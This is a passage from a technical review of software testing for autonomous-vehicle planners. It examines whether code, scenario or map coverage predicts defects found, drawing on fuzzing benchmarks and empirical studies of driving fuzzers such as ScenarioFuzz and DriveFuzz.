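All these measures depend on choices that have little to do with the planner. ASF, for example, divides its rectangle into about 7,700 one-metre blocks. Ten-metre blocks would reduce the number to about 90, and a lane change could go unnoticed. With ten-centimetre blocks, there would be about 770,000, and almost any wobble would make a drive look new. ASF's developers acknowledge that block size might affect the results and leave the question to future work.

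A measure that is too coarse levels off, as code coverage does. If the measure is too fine, coverage never stops growing, but the fuzzer keeps nearly every scenario and its choice of seeds becomes almost random. Continued growth in coverage therefore doesn't show that the fuzzer is finding new problems.

These settings can have a large effect. On one task, Cheng and colleagues found 5, 7, 10 and 8 kinds of failure when they set BehAVExplor's window to 1, 5, 10 and 15 samples. They chose the 0.4 threshold by looking at a few example scenarios. Sheikhi and colleagues found that changing the width of CPS-Fuzz's curves altered the scores but not the ranking of the four tools. The ranking did change with the measure, since random fuzzing beat Hypothesis on the coverage score but lost to it on groups of crashes.

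Coverage also depends on the limits set for each feature. *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features* (2022) describes a measure that takes these limits from the lowest and highest values in the tests. If no test includes a speed above 10 metres a second, the measure doesn't show that higher speeds are missing. Limits based on the vehicle's intended operating conditions would solve this, but someone has to define them. Measures can also be hard to transfer to another system. *SCOUT* (2025) says that PhysCov, parameter coverage and similar measures often rely on simulation-specific abstractions or explicit models of the environment. Situation coverage, which *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) applies to a simulated car, requires the tester to define the situations.

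Greater diversity can also mean less severe failures. *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training a program to create difficult traffic for a neural driving system. Pursuing several goals separately covered a wider range of scenarios and tended to find more failures, but combining the goals into a single score tended to find more severe ones.

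A fuzzer could combine code coverage with one of these measures, since they miss different things. SafePlanner already uses both code coverage and a driving score. A fuzzer could also record how the vehicle was moving when each branch ran. If it grouped speeds into bands five metres a second wide, the gentle stop and the emergency stop would count as different uses of the same braking code. It would still not distinguish the near miss at the stop sign from the safe crossing unless it also recorded the distance to other vehicles. Each added measurement creates more combinations to cover and more thresholds to choose.

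### How companies decide they have tested enough

Developers face the same uncertainty. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who develop or test autonomous vehicles, at nine companies in six countries. Interviewees described expanding their scenario collections with road data and generated scenarios, but none reported an established way to tell when scenario coverage was sufficient. Rare and unforeseen situations were a particular concern, because testers cannot easily count situations that nobody has thought of.

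Some companies use coverage figures to decide whether to continue testing, alongside safety requirements, success rates and collision results. When the figures don't give a clear answer, engineers rely partly on experience, and deadlines and budgets also limit how much they test. Seven of the nine interviewees were already contacts of the researchers, and the group is too small to show that no company has a better method. One interviewee described releasing a system in stages with mileage targets, but another said it was hard to know how much road data was enough.

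## Whether higher coverage means more defects found

A test cannot reveal a defect in code it never executes, so a planner whose parking code has not run may have any number of undetected parking defects. Tests can also miss defects in code they do execute. The tests of the mistyped `target_speed` function reached 100% coverage on every measure, yet all of them passed.

Neither fact shows whether a set of tests with higher coverage will find more defects than one with lower coverage. The extra code covered might contain no defects, or the tests might run it only in situations where it works. Answering this question requires statistical evidence, most of which comes from ordinary software.

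### How the number of tests can create a correlation

Larger test sets usually execute more code and find more defects, so coverage and the number of defects found can rise together even if neither affects the other. Suppose a tester has a pool of 100 scenarios. The planner has ten rarely used branches, and ten of the scenarios reach each branch. Five scenarios reveal a defect, and whether a scenario does so is unrelated to which of these branches it reaches.

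The tester picks n scenarios at random. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*, give the chance that n tests from a pool of N include at least one of the K tests that detect a fault:

p = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n tests from N. With K = 5, the formula gives the chance of finding the defect. With K = 10, it gives the chance of covering a given branch, which is also the average share of the ten branches that are covered.

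| Scenarios picked | Average coverage of the ten branches | Chance of finding the defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 42% | 23% |
| 10 | 67% | 42% |
| 20 | 90% | 68% |
| 40 | over 99% | 93% |

Among sets of ten scenarios, those with higher coverage are no more likely to find the defect than the others, although coverage appears to predict success very well across the rows. A tester who chose scenarios for their coverage would do no better here than one who chose the same number at random.

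### Test suites for five Java programs

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tried to remove the effect of suite size. They built test suites by drawing at random from the developers' tests for five Java programs. For each program, they made 1,000 suites at each of several sizes (3 tests, 10, 30 and so on), for a total of 31,000.

To measure how well a suite finds faults, they used a tool that makes thousands of copies of a program, each with one small artificial fault, such as a reversed condition. A suite detects a fault if it fails on that copy. They calculated the share of all detectable faults that each suite found, and the share it found among faults in the code it executed. The second share reflects how thoroughly a suite tests the code it reaches, whereas the first can rise just because the suite executes more code.

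The table gives rank correlations with statement coverage when suites of all sizes are pooled. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the suites in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

| Program | Lines of code | Correlation with share of all faults | Correlation with share of faults in executed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 283,845 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
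| Closure | 724,089 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB | 178,018 | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 125,659 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time | 80,462 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the correlations between coverage and faults found always fell. For Joda Time they dropped to about zero. For Apache POI, the correlation with the share of all faults found fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size and coverage type. In general, coverage still moderately predicted the share of all faults found, but it only weakly predicted the share found among faults in executed code.

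Decision coverage and a measure similar to MC/DC, both stricter than statement coverage, gave almost the same correlations as it did. Inozemtseva and Holmes conclude that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code, but that developers should not treat a coverage percentage as a quality target.

Chen and colleagues, including Holmes, later objected to holding size constant because developers do not set out to write exactly 100 tests or choose tests at random. Coverage and size are also so closely linked that fixing one leaves little variation in the other. In the invented example, almost every set of 40 scenarios covers all ten branches, so coverage could hardly predict which of those sets find more defects, even if it mattered.

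Their other objection concerns studies of single faults, where a test set either detects the fault or does not. The ordinary correlation between a yes-or-no result and a continuous measure such as coverage cannot reach 1. If the measure follows a bell curve, the maximum is about 0.8 when half the test sets detect the fault, and 0.58 when 10% or 90% do. One real fault was detected by 23 of 6,068 tests, so a random tenth of the tests had a 91% chance of including at least one that detected it. Even a perfect relationship would therefore have produced only a moderate correlation. The objection does not apply directly to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who used rank correlations and the share of thousands of faults that each test set detected.

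Another 2014 study, by Gopinath and others, examined 250 Java projects and reached a different conclusion. According to Chen and colleagues, it found that statement coverage strongly predicted how many artificial faults a project's tests detected, and that also accounting for the number of tests did not improve the prediction. But the study compared different projects, whereas Inozemtseva and Holmes compared test suites for the same program. Projects with high coverage may also have more careful developers, who write better checks.

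A fuzzer for driving software is closer to the fixed-size case than a developer is, because simulation is slow and the time available largely determines how many scenarios the fuzzer can run. Coverage guidance helps if it finds more defects than choosing the same number of scenarios another way. Random suites of unit tests offer only indirect evidence on this, because their tests were not chosen for reaching new code.

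### Ranking fuzzers by coverage and by bugs

Comparing fuzzers that run for equal lengths of time comes closer to answering that question. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, ran ten fuzzers on 24 C programs, 20 times each, for 23 hours per run. The runs produced 341,595 bug reports, which software and two engineers grouped into 235 distinct bugs. In seven of the programs, no fuzzer found any bugs.

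Coverage and the number of bugs found rose together during the runs, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. This is weaker evidence of a link between them than the figure suggests, because both are running totals that grow with time, just as the totals in the invented example grew with the number of scenarios.

After the 23 hours, Böhme and colleagues ranked the fuzzers on each program by branches covered and again by bugs found. The two rankings agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.50. When two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, the share of programs on which the one with more coverage found fewer bugs was usually 10% to 20%. So the fuzzer that covered the most code often did not find the most bugs.

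*In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which Böhme co-wrote, suggests that the bug counts caused much of this disagreement. The researchers reused nine of the fuzzers and 16 test programs from the 2022 experiment, which ran on Google's FuzzBench platform. They also ran eight fuzzers on 18 test programs from Magma, a collection with 138 known bugs. They split each collection in half at random, ranked the fuzzers on each half, and compared the rankings. They repeated this for up to 10,000 splits, and did the same with pairs of single programs.

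| Ranking on one side | Ranking on the other side | FuzzBench, halves | Magma, halves | FuzzBench, single programs | Magma, single programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Bugs | Bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Coverage | Bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

On FuzzBench, ranking fuzzers by the bugs they found in half of the programs poorly predicted their ranking by bugs in the other half. Ranking them by coverage predicted it better. Bugs are rare, so a fuzzer's bug count depends heavily on which programs the researchers include, while coverage gives thousands of small observations per program. On Magma, where bugs are more common, coverage and bugs predicted the ranking by bugs about equally well.

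This is the best evidence in favour of coverage, since every fuzzer had the same amount of time. But nearly all of these fuzzers use coverage to guide their search, so the results mainly show that better fuzzers tend to both cover more code and find more bugs. A memory checker or similar tool could also detect the FuzzBench bugs, but it would miss most driving failures.

### A million short fuzzing sessions

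*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) covers fuzzing that continues for years while developers keep changing the code. Its data come from about 1.12 million sessions across 878 projects in OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software. Most projects have one session a day.

The first session found at least one bug in 36% of projects, and the second found at least one in 20%. The share fell below 5% by the 26th session and then stayed around 2%. Median coverage across the projects kept rising almost linearly over about 2,000 sessions, so most of this growth came after the rate of new bugs had dropped.

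For 5,465 bug reports, Shirai and colleagues could match the session to coverage measurements of the same version of the code. They compared the change in coverage with that in sessions without bugs:

| Change in coverage | Sessions that found a bug | Sessions that found none |
|---|---|---|
| Increase | 51.6% | 20.6% |
| No change | 20.5% | 61.0% |
| Decrease | 27.9% | 18.4% |

Coverage increased far more often in sessions that found a bug than in sessions that didn't. It also decreased more often, which suggests that executing more code is not the whole explanation. Shirai and colleagues think the decreases probably come from large changes to the program. New code often has new bugs and also changes the coverage percentage, so large changes may explain some of the increases too. A tester who fuzzes one fixed version of a planner would not see this effect.

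Pooling data from different projects can mislead. In the same data, the rank correlation between the number of sessions and median coverage was 0.96 across all projects, but the median correlation within individual projects was 0.006. In the encryption library mbedtls, the correlation was −0.99 because the fuzzer kept executing about the same number of lines while the library grew.

### Situation coverage in a simulated car

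Experiments on driving software are fewer and much smaller. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* tested a simple car program in a simple world of straight roads, T-junctions, dead ends, and parked and moving cars. The car had to find a target without crashing, leaving the road or needlessly crossing the centre line. The researchers put faults into its software, such as a halved range for detecting road markings, and chose seven that were easy to trigger.

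They described each map by three distances: from the car's start to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the target to the junction before it. With six levels for each distance, there were 216 possible situations. A generator produced random maps and ran only those whose situation had not come up before. For comparison, a second generator was given the same computing time and ran every map it produced.

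| | Guided by situation coverage | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Maps run | about 170 | 218 |
| Situations covered | about 80% | 36% |
| Faults found, out of seven | 7 | 7 |
| Average faults found per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps that revealed all seven faults | 27% | 20% |

Guidance more than doubled situation coverage but made little difference to the faults found. It helped most with two faults that appear only when the car overtakes. Guided runs revealed these faults 16 percentage points more often. The guided maps had longer routes, so the car had more opportunities to overtake.

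The researchers then varied the number of candidate maps from 200 to 2,500, which raised situation coverage from 38% to 68%. The share of runs that found a fault was only weakly related to coverage, with a linear fit accounting for 17% of the variation (r² = 0.17).

The researchers suggest that the faults were too easy to find, since random testing found them all. The car was also unreliable, with accidents in about a third of runs even when no faults had been added, so an accident could be wrongly attributed to an added fault. A clearer advantage might appear in more mature software, with faults that need a particular sequence of events. The three distances may also have been a poor choice because they don't describe what the other cars do.

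The experiment's design is another reason. Each map that the guided generator ran filled exactly one new situation, so coverage was the number of maps run divided by 216. A larger set of maps can find more faults in total, but there is no reason to expect a larger share of its runs to find one. The weak correlation therefore shows that runs on maps for later situations were not much more likely to find a fault than runs on earlier ones, but it does not show that covering more situations is useless.

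The experiment also did not measure code coverage, so it can't show whether the guided maps executed more of the car's program.

### Which planner defects depend on new code

The value of coverage for a planner depends partly on what its defects are like. Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, examined 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware and sorted them into 13 root causes. These include incorrect algorithms, incorrect calculations, missing checks, wrong conditions and wrong settings. Examples from the experiments on planners and simple driving programs suggest how far coverage could help with each:

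| Root cause | Example | Would reaching new code expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong condition | A program waits for a stop sign to turn green | Yes, on the first visit to a stop sign |
| Wrong condition | Apollo gets stuck when it reroutes just past a stop line | Only in a particular combination of states |
| Missing check | Apollo crosses a double yellow line | No, because the code for the check does not exist |
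| Wrong setting | A side margin is too large for a narrow lane | Only if no earlier scenario had a blocked lane |
| Incorrect algorithm or calculation | An optimizer brakes too late for a stopped car | Usually not, because good and bad plans run the same code |

Coverage helps most when code is wrong every time it runs. Such defects are the easiest to find by any method, and developers who try a new feature even once will probably notice them. Defects that remain in a released planner are more likely to depend on particular distances, timings or combinations. This fits SafePlanner's results, where optimization errors alone account for six of the 15 root causes.

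The list of root causes cannot show how many of the 499 bugs appear only when a scenario reaches code that earlier scenarios missed. Developers' fixes for two wrong conditions can look alike even if one bug causes a failure on every drive and the other only when a pedestrian hesitates. To find out, a researcher could reintroduce each bug, run a long series of scenarios, and record whether the first scenario to fail was also the first to reach some branch.

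### Equal planner coverage, unequal results

No published study appears to relate a planner's code coverage to the number of distinct defects found in equal testing time. The closest, *Empirical Evaluation of Simulation-based Fuzz Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yang, Zhou and Chen), counts failures instead of defects. It compares five fuzzers on Autoware, using the same oracles and the same two sets of 100 starting scenarios. Each fuzzer ran for ten hours on each set, and the figures are averages of the two runs. Map coverage is the share of points, placed every five metres along the roads, that the ego vehicle passed.

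| Fuzzer | Lines of planning code covered | Lines of all measured code covered | Map coverage | Failures after removing duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMOTA | 11.12% | 13.35% | 70% | 17.5 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 11.12% | 13.35% | 51% | 20.5 |
| DriveFuzz | 11.12% | 13.35% | 91% | 23 |
| TM-Fuzzer | 11.12% | 14.30% | 92% | 33 |
| ScenarioFuzz | 11.16% | 13.70% | 97% | 36 |

ScenarioFuzz found twice as many failures as SAMOTA, although their coverage of the planner differed by only 0.04 percentage points, or four lines in every 10,000. Most of ScenarioFuzz's extra lines were connected with a message about exceeding a speed. TM-Fuzzer's higher total came mainly from code that monitors the computer's processes and graphics card, which has little to do with traffic.

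ScenarioFuzz's developers had reported that it achieved higher coverage than DriveFuzz. When both tools started from the same scenarios, ScenarioFuzz covered only slightly more of the planner's code but still found more failures.

Yang and colleagues conclude that code coverage is not a good way to compare these fuzzers. That is fair for line coverage in this set-up, but the planning coverage of 11%, like the plateau at 32%, suggests that much of the counted code could not run. Branch coverage of only the reachable code might have distinguished the fuzzers better. Yang and colleagues also point out that none of the five fuzzers is designed to increase code coverage, and they encourage others to build one that is. The experiment therefore cannot show what a coverage-guided fuzzer would have found in the same ten hours.

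Map coverage seems to predict failures much better, but the way failures are counted favours it. Yang and colleagues treat two failures as duplicates only if they are of the same type and less than 30 metres and ten seconds apart. If a planner cuts every corner because of one defect, a fuzzer that visits more corners will record more failures from that same defect.

### Why driving fuzzers are hard to compare

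Published comparisons usually vary more than the fuzzers themselves. Yang and colleagues gave each fuzzer different starting scenarios to see how much they mattered. These are the average numbers of failures on InterFuser, a neural driving system, in two of CARLA's towns:

| Fuzzer | Town01 | Town05 |
|---|---|---|
| SAMOTA | 27 | 26.5 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 34 | 63 |
| DriveFuzz | 63 | 63 |
| TM-Fuzzer | 54 | 116 |
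| ScenarioFuzz | 81 | 65.5 |

ScenarioFuzz performed best in Town01, and TM-Fuzzer in Town05. TM-Fuzzer adds and removes vehicles around the ego vehicle during a drive, and Town05's multi-lane roads give it more room to cause lane changes and overtaking. A paper that used only one of these towns could accurately report either fuzzer as the best, depending on the town.

Even in the same town, two starting sets generated by the same method gave very different results. On LMDrive, a driving system based on a language model, SAMOTA found 10 failures from one set and 50 from the other. Each fuzzer had one run per set, so chance probably explains part of the difference, especially because many driving failures do not recur when a tester repeats the scenario.

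The fuzzers' oracles also differ. By default, DriveFuzz reports a vehicle as stuck after 20 seconds, ScenarioFuzz after 30 and TM-Fuzzer after 60. If the ego vehicle waits 40 seconds behind a delivery van, DriveFuzz and ScenarioFuzz report a failure but TM-Fuzzer does not. DriveFuzz counts any speed above the limit as speeding, whereas TM-Fuzzer allows up to 2 kilometres per hour over it. AV-Fuzzer's original oracle detects only collisions.

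Some reported failures are not the planner's fault. Yang and colleagues checked 100 failures that TM-Fuzzer found in InterFuser and judged that the ego vehicle did not cause 13 of them, including 12 of the 34 collisions. In one collision from their LMDrive tests, the ego vehicle entered a junction on green and another car ran a red light. A fuzzer that generates reckless traffic can raise its failure count without revealing anything about the planner.

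The standard for a false alarm can change the result. In that sample, all 44 cases of crossing a lane marking counted as genuine. In a later ten-hour run, Yang and colleagues judged 12 of 14 such cases to be false alarms, probably because they now dismissed brief crossings that endangered nobody. They also wrote filters based on where the ego vehicle was hit, how long it stayed out of its lane and whether the traffic ahead had stopped. The filters cut that run's reports from 36 to 16, of which two were false alarms.

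Failures must still be traced to the defects that caused them. SafePlanner did this by hand, but few comparisons include that much work. Patching the planner would be a firmer test. If one patch removes 60 failures, they probably share a defect and should count as one.

Careful counting would not solve a problem that Madadi and colleagues measured: the ranking of fuzzers by bugs found in one FuzzBench program barely predicted their ranking on another. They could reduce this noise by averaging over 16 programs, but Yang and colleagues had only three driving systems, of which only Autoware had a conventional planner.
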